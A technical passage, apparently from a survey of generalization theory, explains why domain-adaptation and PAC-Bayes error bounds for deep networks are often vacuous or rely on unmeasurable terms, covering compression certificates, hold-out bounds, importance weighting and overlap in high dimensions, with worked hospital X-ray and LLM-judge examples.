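In deep networks, training can make λ large. Domain-adversarial training aims to produce features (numbers that the network computes from an input) with the same distribution in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the feature distributions match exactly but the classifier mislabels every input from the target domain.

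Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −½ and 3/2" is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it. Now suppose the network learns the feature

z = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and z = x − 1 for x > 0.

In both domains z is uniform between 0 and 1, so every divergence between the feature distributions is 0. But the source is positive for z above ½, and the target for z below ½. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, and only the source input is positive. Whatever a classifier answers at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

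R_S(h) + R_T(h) = 1.

A classifier can have a source error of 0 and a measured divergence of 0, yet be wrong on every target input. The HΔH bound still holds in this case because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but the developer cannot see that rise without target labels.

If the network instead used z = 2 − x for target inputs, the features would match just as well and a single threshold would classify both domains perfectly. Both versions have the same source error and the same divergence, so minimizing the training objective does not favor the better one.

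Zhao and colleagues also offer an upper bound without λ. It is the sum of the source error, a divergence and the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Measuring that difference also requires target labels. They state the bound for any class, but it needs the true labelling rule to belong to the class. Without that condition, low source error and a small divergence would guarantee low target error under covariate shift, where the labelling difference is 0, and this would contradict the impossibility theorem. For example, suppose the class contains only the models "always positive" and "always negative", and a single labelling rule makes all source inputs negative and all target inputs positive. All three terms are 0 for "always negative", so the formula would limit its target error to 0 when it is actually 1.

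Their lower bound covers cases where the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. If the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions, then

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )².

The pneumonia rates are 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, which gives a label distance of about 0.41, so with perfectly matched features the two errors add up to at least 0.084. A simpler argument raises this lower bound to 0.332. With matched features, a classifier flags the same share of patients in both hospitals. A model that made no mistakes at Mount Sinai would flag 34.2% of patients in Indiana, where only 1.0% are positive, so its error there would be at least 0.332. Flagging a different share can reduce the error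 in Indiana only by adding at least as much error at Mount Sinai, so the sum is still at least 0.332.

When label frequencies differ between domains, domain-invariant training that fully achieves its aim must therefore make errors in at least one of them. Equal frequencies do not guarantee low error either. In the one-dimensional example, half the inputs in each domain are positive, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is 0 although the errors in the two domains add up to 1.

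The paper also reports training a domain-adversarial network on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although other effects of long training could also contribute. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

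### A smaller unknown

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of models drawn at random from a distribution ρ, called the posterior, which training produces. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, use this averaging to avoid the search for the worst pair of models. Draw two models from ρ and show them the same input. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, because there are only two labels. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Averaged over inputs and pairs of models, this gives an identity for the average error in either domain:

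R(ρ) = ½ d(ρ) + e(ρ),

where d(ρ) is the probability that the two models disagree and e(ρ) the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting the source version from the target version gives

R_T(ρ) ≤ R_S(ρ) + ½ |d_T(ρ) − d_S(ρ)| + λ_ρ, with λ_ρ = |e_T(ρ) − e_S(ρ)|.

This improves on the HΔH bound in several ways. A developer can estimate the change in average disagreement without searching over all networks, and it is never larger than the change for the worst pair. When the domains are identical, both added terms are 0. This was not true of a looser version from 2013, because its unknown term included the target error of the best possible posterior.

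But λ_ρ still depends on target labels. Suppose two random models disagree on 4% of source images and are both wrong on 1%, so R_S(ρ) is 0.03. On target images, they disagree 10% of the time. If they are both wrong on 1% of target images, λ_ρ is 0 and the target error is 0.06. If the target labels are reversed, they are both wrong on 89% of target images, so λ_ρ is 0.88 and the target error is 0.94. The developer can't measure any difference between the two cases without target labels.

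The term is also large in the cases that matter most for deployment. Networks trained on the same source data may all learn the same misleading cue, such as a hospital's metal marker, and then make the same mistakes elsewhere. Shared mistakes do not show up as disagreement. In the extreme case, where ρ produces almost identical networks, both disagreement rates are close to 0 and the bound becomes

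R_T(ρ) ≤ R_S(ρ) + |R_T(ρ) − R_S(ρ)|,

which is true of any two numbers. Germain and colleagues say plainly that they cannot control or estimate λ_ρ, and that they assume it is low and neglect it. This is reasonable for the learning algorithm that they derive from the bound, but a hospital that leaves out λ_ρ no longer has a bound.

### Assuming, measuring or limiting the unknown part

Researchers can confirm that λ is small on benchmarks, where they have the target labels. Assuming the same for a new hospital means extrapolating from those benchmarks. The assumption is plausible for a rich class of networks when the hospitals define pneumonia in the same way. Radiologists can read images from many hospitals, which suggests that some accurate rule exists for all of them, and a large enough network could probably approximate it. However, such a class also has a divergence close to its maximum.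 Treating only the last layers as H reduces the divergence, but Zhao and colleagues' example shows that λ can then rise from 0 to 1 during training.

Labelling a few target images solves the problem of the unknown λ, mostly by making the adaptation bound unnecessary. The hospital could use the labels to limit λ, since the summed source and target error of any one model in H is an upper limit on it, but the same labels give a better bound on R_T(h) directly. With 200 labelled target images and δ = 0.05, the hold-out margin is 0.087, and the resulting bound contains neither λ nor a divergence. Limiting λ requires a similar margin for some other model's target error, and the adaptation bound then adds the divergence and the source error. If that model were h itself, the right-hand side would already contain R_T(h). Reusing one estimate of λ for many models has little advantage, because 200 labels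 can cover 100 models fixed in advance with a margin of 0.138.

The remaining option is a conditional bound, which gives a maximum error on the assumption that the unmeasured part is no larger than some chosen value. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply it to variables that a language model cannot observe. Some of these, such as who wrote the text, are not in the text itself, and others are lost when a model converts the text into numbers.

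They assume that covariate shift and overlap would hold if the hidden variables were included. Their starting point is a standard estimate of the target loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions), which reweights source examples by the density ratio and corrects the result with a second model that predicts the loss. Because this estimate uses only what the language model can represent, it can be wrong, but by no more than

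k · σ · ν.

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting an example's loss, and ν, the root mean square of the density ratio. The factor k is the assumed strength of the hidden variables. It combines how much they would help predict the loss, how much they would add to the variation in the density ratio, and how closely these two effects correlate. k has no upper limit and cannot be estimated from the source data or the unlabelled target data.

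In their first experiment, the source was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problems. The standard estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was too optimistic on both targets, especially the one with changed logic. As Lin and colleagues raised k, their worst-case figure reached the true performance. They needed target labels to find that value of k, so the experiment shows that a suitable k exists but not whether anyone would have chosen it beforehand.

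The measured overlap also depended on how the problems were represented as numbers. Under most of the weaker representations tested, the original problems and those with changed logic overlapped almost perfectly, because these representations did not capture the change. GPT-4.1's representation showed a much larger difference and left less to be explained by the hidden variables. This is a serious problem for judging a shift from measured overlap, since a poor representation can lose the information that distinguishes two domains and so make them look alike.

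The other experiments used the worst-case figure as a training objective. Lin and colleagues generated labels for Amazon reviews from ten known text features and hid some of the features, so they knew the true k. Their method's advantage over standard adjustment grew as the hidden features became more important. They also tried a range of k values on two real datasets. Target performance was best at a k of about 0.8 for sentences rated by emotional tone, where the domains differed in the writer's intent, and at about 0.06 for hate speech on two social networks. Raising k further made training more cautious and the models worse.

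The best values of k differ by a factor of about 13, so no default would suit both datasets. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing k by hiding some features the model has, measuring their strength, and assuming that the truly hidden features are of similar strength. This gives a developer some basis for the choice, but only target labels can show whether the assumption is correct.

A hospital could also use the formula to find the largest acceptable k. Suppose the estimated target error is 0.05, the highest acceptable error is 0.10, σ is 0.2 and ν is 1.2. The error stays within the limit as long as k is below about 0.21. Hidden variables as strong as those in the hate-speech data would keep the error within the limit, but ones as strong as those in the emotion data could push it well above. Radiologists and engineers who know both hospitals can at least argue about which case is closer to their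 own.

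## The sample-size term: why it was vacuous for deep networks and how it shrank

Unlike the divergence and λ, the sample-size term appears in every bound of this kind, even when the distribution does not shift. To examine it alone, suppose the model is deployed on S, the same distribution that supplied its training data. The bound then only has to limit how far the training error can fall below R_S(h).

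### Counting the models that training could return

The hold-out bound fails on training data because the model depends on them. The oldest remedy is to demand a bound that holds for every model in the class at once. If the class has N models and each one's bound may fail with probability δ/N, all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The hold-out margin then becomes

√( ln(N/δ) / 2n_S ).

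The margin depends on N only through its logarithm, so choosing among a million models adds little to it. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin rises from 0.005 to 0.013. N is far larger for deep networks. If a computer stores each of the 6,963,081 parameters in Zech and colleagues' network in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power of 223 million, and the margin is about 39.

The VC dimension v gives a better count. Two models that label every example in the same way don't need separate shares of δ, and a class with VC dimension v can label n inputs in at most (en/v)^v ways when n is at least v (here e is 2.718). The standard proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, which doubles n. The resulting margin, apart from a small part for δ, is

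√( 4v ln(2en_S/v) / n_S ).

The sample-size term depends only on the ratio of n_S to v. A margin of 0.1 requires a ratio of about 4,000, so even the linear review classifiers of Ben-David and colleagues, with v = 1,601, would need 6.4 million labelled reviews. Most modern image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. In these networks, v grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers, so it exceeds the number of weights. The pneumonia network would need more than 28 billion labelled X-rays, but the NIH training set had about 78,000.

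Covering numbers refine the count again. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of models needed to come within a chosen distance of every model in it, and its logarithm replaces ln N. In *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, Vural and Karaca (2025) derived covering numbers for networks that map two domains to shared features, including domain-adversarial ones. They prove that the losses measured in training control the target loss if the number of samples grows with the square of the network's depth and the square of its width. They also suggest weighting the target loss in proportion to the square root of the number of labelled target examples, so that a few labels don't dominate training. Earlier theory offered little on either point. But the result gives a rate of growth rather than a usable error bound, and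 the rate still depends on the network's size. Doubling the width of a fully connected network quadruples the sufficient sample, just as it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

### McAllester's bound

PAC-Bayes bounds give the models unequal shares of δ. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over models that should favour the ones that training is likely to return. The bound limits R_S(ρ), the average error of the posterior ρ.

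The proof extends the one for the hold-out bound. Write Δ(h) for R_S(h) − R̂_S(h). For any single model fixed in advance, the average of e^(tΔ(h)) over samples is at most e^(t²/8n_S). The same limit holds after averaging over models from π, because π doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_π[e^(tΔ(h))] ≤ e^(t²/8n_S) / δ.

An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then converts an average over the prior into an average over any posterior, including one chosen after seeing the data:

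t · E_ρ[Δ(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^(tΔ(h))].

Combining the two gives

R_S(ρ) ≤ R̂_S(ρ) + t/8n_S + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / t.

David McAllester, whose work in the late 1990s founded much of this field, also gave a form that does better when errors are rare:

R_S(ρ) ≤ R̂_S(ρ)/γ + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n_S).

R̂_S(ρ) is the average error of the posterior's models on the n_S training examples. KL(ρ‖π) measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior, and is 0 if they are identical. The developer picks γ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. A γ close to 1 leaves the training error almost unchanged but inflates the second term, while γ = 0.5 doubles the training error and minimizes the second term. For a fixed KL, the second term falls like 1/n_S, faster than the 1/√n_S of the VC margin.

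The number of parameters no longer appears explicitly, but KL usually grows with it. A common choice is to add noise of width s to every weight, with π centred on the untrained network and ρ on the trained one. KL is then the sum, over all weights, of the squared distance each has moved, divided by 2s². If each of the 6,963,081 weights moves by one noise width, KL is about 3.5 million. With 78,000 images and γ = 0.5, the second term is 89. To bring it down to 0.1, the typical weight could move only about 3% of a noise width. More noise would lower KL, but very noisy weights cause more mistakes and raise R̂_S(ρ), so an uninformed prior leaves little room for learning.

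Part of this KL does not depend on what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show that such rescaling can make the KL arbitrarily large. Their algorithm searches for the rescaling with the smallest KL. On networks for digits and small photographs, the KL it found was typically about a quarter of the original. The bounds roughly halved, and some fell below 1 for the first time, but halving a term of 89 would still leave it far above 1.

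### Learning the prior from data

A larger gain comes from moving the prior closer to where training will end. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a data-dependent prior can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one.

1. Split the labelled examples at random into two parts.
2. Train a network on the first part and centre the prior on its weights.
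3. Continue training on both parts and centre the posterior on the result.
4. Compute R̂_S(ρ) on the second part only, and use the size of that part in place of n_S.

The bound remains valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second part. The posterior may depend on it, since the bound holds for every posterior at once.

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 labelled images and chooses γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05. With a prior centred on the untrained network, the posterior has a training error of 0.03 and a KL of 20,000. The bound is 0.03/0.8 + 20,003/16,000, or 1.29. Choosing γ = 0.5 would have given 0.86, which is still worse than guessing between two balanced classes. If the hospital instead trains the prior on 25,000 of the images, the final posterior again has an error of 0.03, measured on the other 25,000, but its KL is only 100. The bound becomes 0.03/0.8 + 103/8,000, or 0.050, about 25 times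 smaller than the original 1.29 even though only half the images now count towards the denominator.

If the second round of training changes nothing, KL is 0 and the procedure becomes a hold-out test of a randomised network. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) comes close to this. It trained the prior for an 18-layer network on 60% or 70% of the training images in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Almost all the learning took place during this first round, which the PAC-Bayes term does not measure, and the final KL was only 1.62. The bound was 0.140, against a test error of 0.113.

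### Models that fit in a few bits

Compression bounds get a small KL in another way, by choosing a model with a short description. Fix a code in advance that assigns each model a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A model with an L-bit string can then receive a share 2^(−L) of δ, because these shares add up to at most 1. In the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use, the bound for an error rate is

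R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n_S ).

The compression bound applies to a single deterministic model. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 allows about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, to describe the model. No useful image network can be described from scratch in 180 bytes. But anything fixed before the certification data were drawn can go into the decoder without adding to the bit count, so a developer can start from a large pretrained model and count only the bits that describe the change to it.

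*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this idea to language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. LoRA, the usual way to adapt such a judge without retraining all its weights, trains a small set of additional weights, but on the largest benchmark these still took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe. The paper's method, LoRA-GT, trains far fewer values, rounds them to a few bits and uses one scale factor for all layers instead of one per layer. For a judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest version stores 32 two-bit values and one 16-bit scale, 80 bits in total. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with δ = 0.05.

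| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.265 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.112 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.169 |

For ordinary LoRA, every bound was vacuous. A bound of 0.169 on a test error of 0.162 is very tight, and it applies to a model that someone could deploy. Lamb and colleagues describe the accuracy lost through compression as generally slight, but on Egida the certifiable judge makes over 60% more mistakes than the one without a useful certificate. The bounds also require the pretrained judge to be independent of the certification examples, a condition that fails if its developers had already trained it on the same benchmark.

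A prompt is another short description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, left Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for an instruction that made it detect hate speech. They used a language model's probability for each instruction as the prior, so short, natural instructions had a small KL. Telling that model beforehand that the task was hate-speech detection reduced the KL of one handwritten instruction from 39.6 to 26.9. The best reported bound, with 160 examples, was 0.468 for the instruction "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 0.112. The formula they cite gives about 0.61 when applied to their printed numbers, so the reported bound needs some caution. They say that the bound may not be low enough to be useful.

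A language model trained from scratch can't be encoded as a small change to a known starting point, so Qiu and colleagues encode the training process instead. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, an algorithm uses a teacher model to select one, and the code records only which candidate it selected. This record is short when the student and teacher assign similar probabilities, so its length depends on how much the student still has to learn, not on its parameter count. The code came to about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. The code used fewer bits per parameter for larger models, and the bounds tightened as models grew, up to billions of parameters.

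These bounds limit the average logarithmic loss per token, not an error rate. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a code of one bit per parameter adds at least 0.64 to the training loss, and a code of four bits adds at least 2.0. Random guessing has a loss of 10.8. The guarantee is therefore informative about how well a language model predicts text, but it does not directly measure whether the model's answers are correct.

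### The model that the bound covers

Much of this work can fairly be criticized because its guarantees cover a different model from the one in use. McAllester's bound covers a network whose weights get fresh random noise at each prediction. Qiu and colleagues certify the student, but the developer may want to deploy the teacher. Lamb and colleagues avoid this problem by deploying the compressed judge itself, and accept its extra mistakes.

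Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to transfer a guarantee. Let f be the network in use and h a surrogate, a second model that has a good bound of its own. The triangle inequality for classification error gives

R_S(f) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(f, h).

Measuring the disagreement R_S(f, h) requires no labels, so a hold-out bound on fresh unlabelled inputs limits it. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate for a network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST) and for an 18-layer network on CIFAR10. One kind, Pick-To-Learn, describes a model by the few training examples needed to rebuild it. The bounds below are for the original, unmodified networks.

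| Surrogate | Bound, MNIST | Bound, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 0.018 | 0.174 |
| Compressed model | 0.035 | 0.351 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 0.039 | 0.571 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.048 | 0.281 |
| *Actual test error of the original network* | *0.005* | *0.058* |

An older family of bounds, which uses the size of the weights, gave values above a million on MNIST and far higher ones on CIFAR10. The newer bounds are far smaller, but on CIFAR10 the transfer still doubled the bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogate had a bound of 0.140, and adding the disagreement raised it to 0.281, for a network that is wrong less than 6% of the time. On Amazon reviews, the bound for the language model GPT-2 was barely non-vacuous, at 0.152 on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, when the test loss was 0.010.

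### A disputed bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, give a bound that needs no surrogate, noise or compression. They divide the input space into regions, count the training examples in each, and add a term computed from these counts to the training error. With their best partition, they obtained bounds from 0.300 to 0.457 for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Bazinet and colleagues nevertheless list the bound as vacuous.

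Much of the disagreement comes from different calculations. Than and Phan acknowledge that their bound is vacuous below roughly 10,000 examples, and Bazinet and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR10, which have at most 60,000 training images. The bound was 0.866 and 0.906 on these datasets, while random guessing among ten classes has an error of 0.9. Even these values required a separate set of unlabelled images to define the regions, because the theorem needs regions chosen without the training set. According to Bazinet and colleagues, the original calculation had clustered the training images. When they used random regions instead, the bounds exceeded 1. Than and Phan now explicitly state that the regions must not depend on the training set, and their best partition comes from ImageNet's separate validation images.

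The bound's validity is a more basic problem than its tightness. With the best partition, the added term is 0.265 for every network, because it doesn't depend on the network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary deep networks can fit random labels almost perfectly. If the ImageNet labels were assigned at random, such a network would have a training error near 0 and a bound near 0.27, yet it would be wrong on 99.9% of new images with random labels. Than and Phan state their theorem for any model, including one that depends on the training data, so this example contradicts it. The likely fault is a step in the proof that replaces the trained model with a fixed one, which isn't valid when the model depends on the training data. The theorem therefore can't explain why all 30 reported bounds lie above the networks' test errors.

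### Why no such bound is always tight

The random-label example also shows why a valid bound must sometimes be loose. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues made the general argument in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (2023). They consider bounds computed from the training sample and the trained model, where the model is overparameterised, meaning it is flexible enough to fit the sample whatever its labels are. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

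A model h can fit its training set perfectly whether or not it predicts well on new inputs. If h is the correct labelling rule, its error is 0. If the labels of all inputs outside the training set are coin flips unrelated to h, its error on new inputs is 0.5. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two gives the same number, which must differ from the true error by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The earlier argument about reversed target labels is similar, but here there is no shift. Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that use knowledge of the learning algorithm, and find that an algorithm that learns certain sets of distributions well cannot have a bound that is tight everywhere.

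The result rules out a formula that a developer could apply to any overparameterised network and expect to be tight. It still allows tight bounds in particular cases, such as that of the judges. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior gives more weight to some models than others before training, and the bound is small only when training returns models to which the prior gave enough weight. Otherwise the bound is valid but useless, even for a network that works well.

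### The case for holding out data

Fresh labelled examples distinguish the two worlds, because h would be right on them in the first and wrong on half of them in the second. This is why a hold-out bound can be tight for any network. Hold-out bounds also do well in experiments meant to support other methods. The best surrogate in Bazinet and colleagues' table is trained on a random subset and tested on the rest, which is a hold-out bound followed by a transfer. To measure disagreement on CIFAR10, they set aside about 9,000 images and ignored the labels. Had they used those labels, a hold-out bound for the original network would have been about 0.074 at the same error rate and δ = 0.01, less than half of their best result. Their method makes sense when the extra images have no labels.

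On ImageNet, the same comparison is unfavourable to Than and Phan's bound. They used the 50,000 validation images to define regions and obtained a bound of 0.300 for their best-scoring network. A hold-out bound computed from the same images would be 0.209, provided nobody had used those images to choose the network.

Lamb and colleagues make the strongest argument for certificates over hold-out bounds, which is that safety labels are scarce and an example set aside for testing can't be used for training. When they held out very little data, their certificates were tighter, by up to 0.27 on Egida. However, the hold-out bounds became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis, or roughly 80 to 300 examples. On BeaverTails the two kinds of bound stayed within 0.03 of each other, and holding out 3,000 of its 300,567 examples would barely affect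 training. If the ordinary LoRA judge kept its error of 0.141, its hold-out bound would be 0.163, which is lower than the certificate of 0.169 for the less accurate compressed judge.

So bounds computed on training data are worth the effort mainly when there are only hundreds of labels, or when the aim is to understand why networks generalise. On the second point, Lamb and colleagues raise the same objection to hold-out bounds as Nagarajan does.

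Everything above, including the hold-out bound, relies on labelled examples from the distribution where the model will be used. A surrogate doesn't remove this requirement, because unlabelled images from a new hospital would show only how often f and h disagree there. Correcting with density ratios can multiply the sample-size term as well as the error. Lamb and colleagues exclude any change to the monitored model, its settings or its prompts, so the figure of 0.169 no longer applies once the developer replaces that model with a new version.

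## The domain-shift term: density ratios, overlap and distances between inputs

If covariate shift and overlap both hold, the target error can be computed from source labels. The density ratio w(x), which is the target probability of an input x divided by its source probability, can then replace both the divergence and λ.

### Reweighting the source mistakes

Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the model h mislabels the pair (x, y) and 0 otherwise. Summing over all pairs,

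R_T(h) = Σ T(x) P(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ S(x) w(x) P(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = E_S[ w(x) ℓ(x, y) ].

Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both domains, and overlap guarantees that T(x) equals S(x) times a finite w(x). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves the version for continuous inputs. Unlabelled inputs from both domains determine w and labelled source examples determine the rest, so no term is left unmeasured.

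In the brightness example with four levels, the deployed rule misclassified only level 2, which has probability 0.2 in the source and 0.4 in the target. The weight of level 2 is therefore 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and the weighted source error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which equals the target error. The HΔH bound also gave 0.4, but only for someone who already knew that λ was 0.

To turn the identity into a bound for deep networks, Breitholtz and Johansson combine it with McAllester's bound. That bound requires a loss between 0 and 1, whereas the weighted loss can be as large as β∞, the largest value of w. So they divide the weighted loss by β∞, apply the bound, and multiply the result by β∞:

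R_T(ρ) ≤ R̂_w(ρ)/γ + β∞ · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n_S),

where R̂_w(ρ) is the average weighted error on the source examples. In the error term the division and the multiplication cancel. The sample-size term was never divided, so it ends up β∞ times larger.

Suppose KL is 1,000, n_S is 50,000, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Without a shift, the sample-size term is 1,003/25,000, or about 0.04. With β∞ = 11, it is about 0.44. If the weighted error is 0.03, γ = 0.5 doubles it to 0.06. The bound then rises from 0.10 without a shift to 0.50 with one, which is no better than guessing between two balanced classes. Reducing the sample-size term to 0.04 again would take 550,000 source examples.

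β∞ is a modest 11 in an X-ray task that Breitholtz and Johansson built by mixing two public collections. About 9% of the source images came from the collection that supplied all the target images, so each of those images was about 11 times (1/0.091) as likely in the target as in the source. In general, if the target patients are a subgroup that makes up a share s of the source patients, overlap is certain and β∞ is 1/s. It would be about 2 if the target were only the women among the source patients, and 100 if it were a group that makes up 1% of them.

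Hold-out bounds also become looser. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin β∞ times wider for a loss between 0 and β∞ than for a loss between 0 and 1, so 10,000 held-out source examples give a margin of 0.135 instead of 0.012. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so getting back to 0.012 takes 121 times as many examples.

### Bounds that add and bounds that multiply

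The HΔH bound adds its divergence to the sample-size term, so a shift does not change how many examples the developer needs, but more data does not remove the divergence. In the importance-weighted bound, the shift makes each example count for less, but the whole penalty shrinks to zero as n_S grows, and with γ close to 1 the bound approaches the target error. In the worked example, β∞ = 11 adds 0.40 to the bound at 50,000 examples. Leaving λ aside, a bound that instead added a divergence of 0.2 would be smaller at 50,000 examples and larger beyond about 100,000.

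Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 published bounds, of which 22 add the two terms and three multiply them. All but one of the additive bounds contain a term that requires target labels. Two of the three multiplicative bounds have no such term under covariate shift and overlap.

One of those two is the work of Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*. It starts from the identity behind λ_ρ, R_T(ρ) = ½ d_T(ρ) + e_T(ρ), which splits the error into disagreements and shared mistakes. Only the shared mistakes require target labels, and no target input is more than β∞ times as likely as in the source, so

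R_T(ρ) ≤ ½ d_T(ρ) + β∞ e_S(ρ) + η.

The last term, η, accounts for target inputs that cannot occur in the source. It is at most the proportion of the target made up of such inputs, and it is 0 when overlap holds. In the finite-sample version, β∞ also multiplies the source margin, which contains 2KL(ρ‖π) instead of KL(ρ‖π).

In the earlier example of two random models, which disagree on 10% of target images and are both wrong on 1% of source images, reversed target labels could raise the target error to 0.94. With covariate shift, overlap and β∞ = 11, the two models can both be wrong on at most 11% of target images, so the error is at most 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16.

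The importance-weighted bound is usually smaller because it gives each mistake its own weight. The multiplicative bound gives every shared mistake the largest weight, β∞, even on images that are rarer in the target than in the source. However, it requires only β∞ rather than the weight of every image. In their learning algorithm, Germain and colleagues tune β∞ instead of measuring it, which is reasonable for training but gives no guarantee.

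They also prove a more general form, in which the source term can be √(E_S[w²] · e_S(ρ)). This term can be finite even when β∞ is infinite, as it is for many distributions.

### Why overlap fails in high dimensions

If the loss is at most 1, the variance of the weighted average loss over n_S examples is at most E_S[w²]/n_S, compared with 1/n_S without weights. Statisticians therefore call n_S/E_S[w²] the effective sample size. The mean squared weight E_S[w²] is 1 when the domains are identical and never exceeds β∞.

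Suppose a single feature has a normal distribution with variance 1 in both domains, and its mean is 0 in the source and 0.1 in the target. The density ratio is exp(0.1x − 0.005), and its mean square over the source is e^0.01, or about 1.01. Weighting source examples by this ratio reduces the effective sample size by about 1%. Now suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with the same shift. The ratios multiply, so the mean square is e^10, or about 22,000, and 50,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about two.

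Most source examples then have almost no influence, even though each individual feature looks nearly the same in both domains. Half of all source examples have a weight below 0.007, and about 0.08% of them carry half of the total weight.

The importance-weighted bound is vacuous in this example because β∞ is infinite. This is true even with one feature, since the ratio exp(0.1x − 0.005) grows without limit as x grows. The two domains do overlap, in that every value of x is possible in both, but the bound needs strict overlap, which also requires the ratio to have a finite maximum.

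D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how much strict overlap demands. They studied comparisons of treated and untreated people, but the mathematics is the same for two domains. With m features, the average gap between the domains' means can be at most

√( (β∞ − 1) s² / m ),

where s² is the largest variance of the source data in any direction. For β∞ = 11 and 1,000 independent features of variance 1, the limit is 0.1. For 100,000 such features it is 0.01. Adding features therefore makes the assumption stronger, even though a developer might add them to make covariate shift more plausible.

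This calculation exaggerates the problem for images, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, s² grows with m and the limit need not shrink. But D'Amour and colleagues have a second result that does not depend on the correlations. If no input is more than 11 times as likely in one domain as in the other, no classifier can distinguish source from target inputs, in equal numbers, with accuracy above 11/12 (91.7%).

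Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognising network was well above that limit. If its 99.9% accuracy holds at each hospital, it marks at least 99.9% of target images and at most 0.1% of source images as coming from the target. The images it marks this way are therefore on average at least 999 times as likely in the target as in the source, so β∞ is at least 999. This raises the sample-size term from 0.04 to 40. Even with a KL of 0, the term would be 0.12, and 50,000 source images would count as at most about 50.

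A developer can make the multiplier finite by capping the weights at some value c, but the bound must then include whatever the cap removes:

R_T(h) ≤ E_S[ min(w, c) ℓ ] + 1 − E_S[ min(w, c) ].

The multiplier on the sample-size term is now c. For one normally distributed feature whose mean moves by 0.5, a cap of 11 removes almost none of the weight, so the bound is useful even though β∞ is infinite. For the 1,000 features above, the same cap removes 69% of the total weight, so the bound would not be useful even if the model made no mistakes.

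### What wrong weights do to a bound

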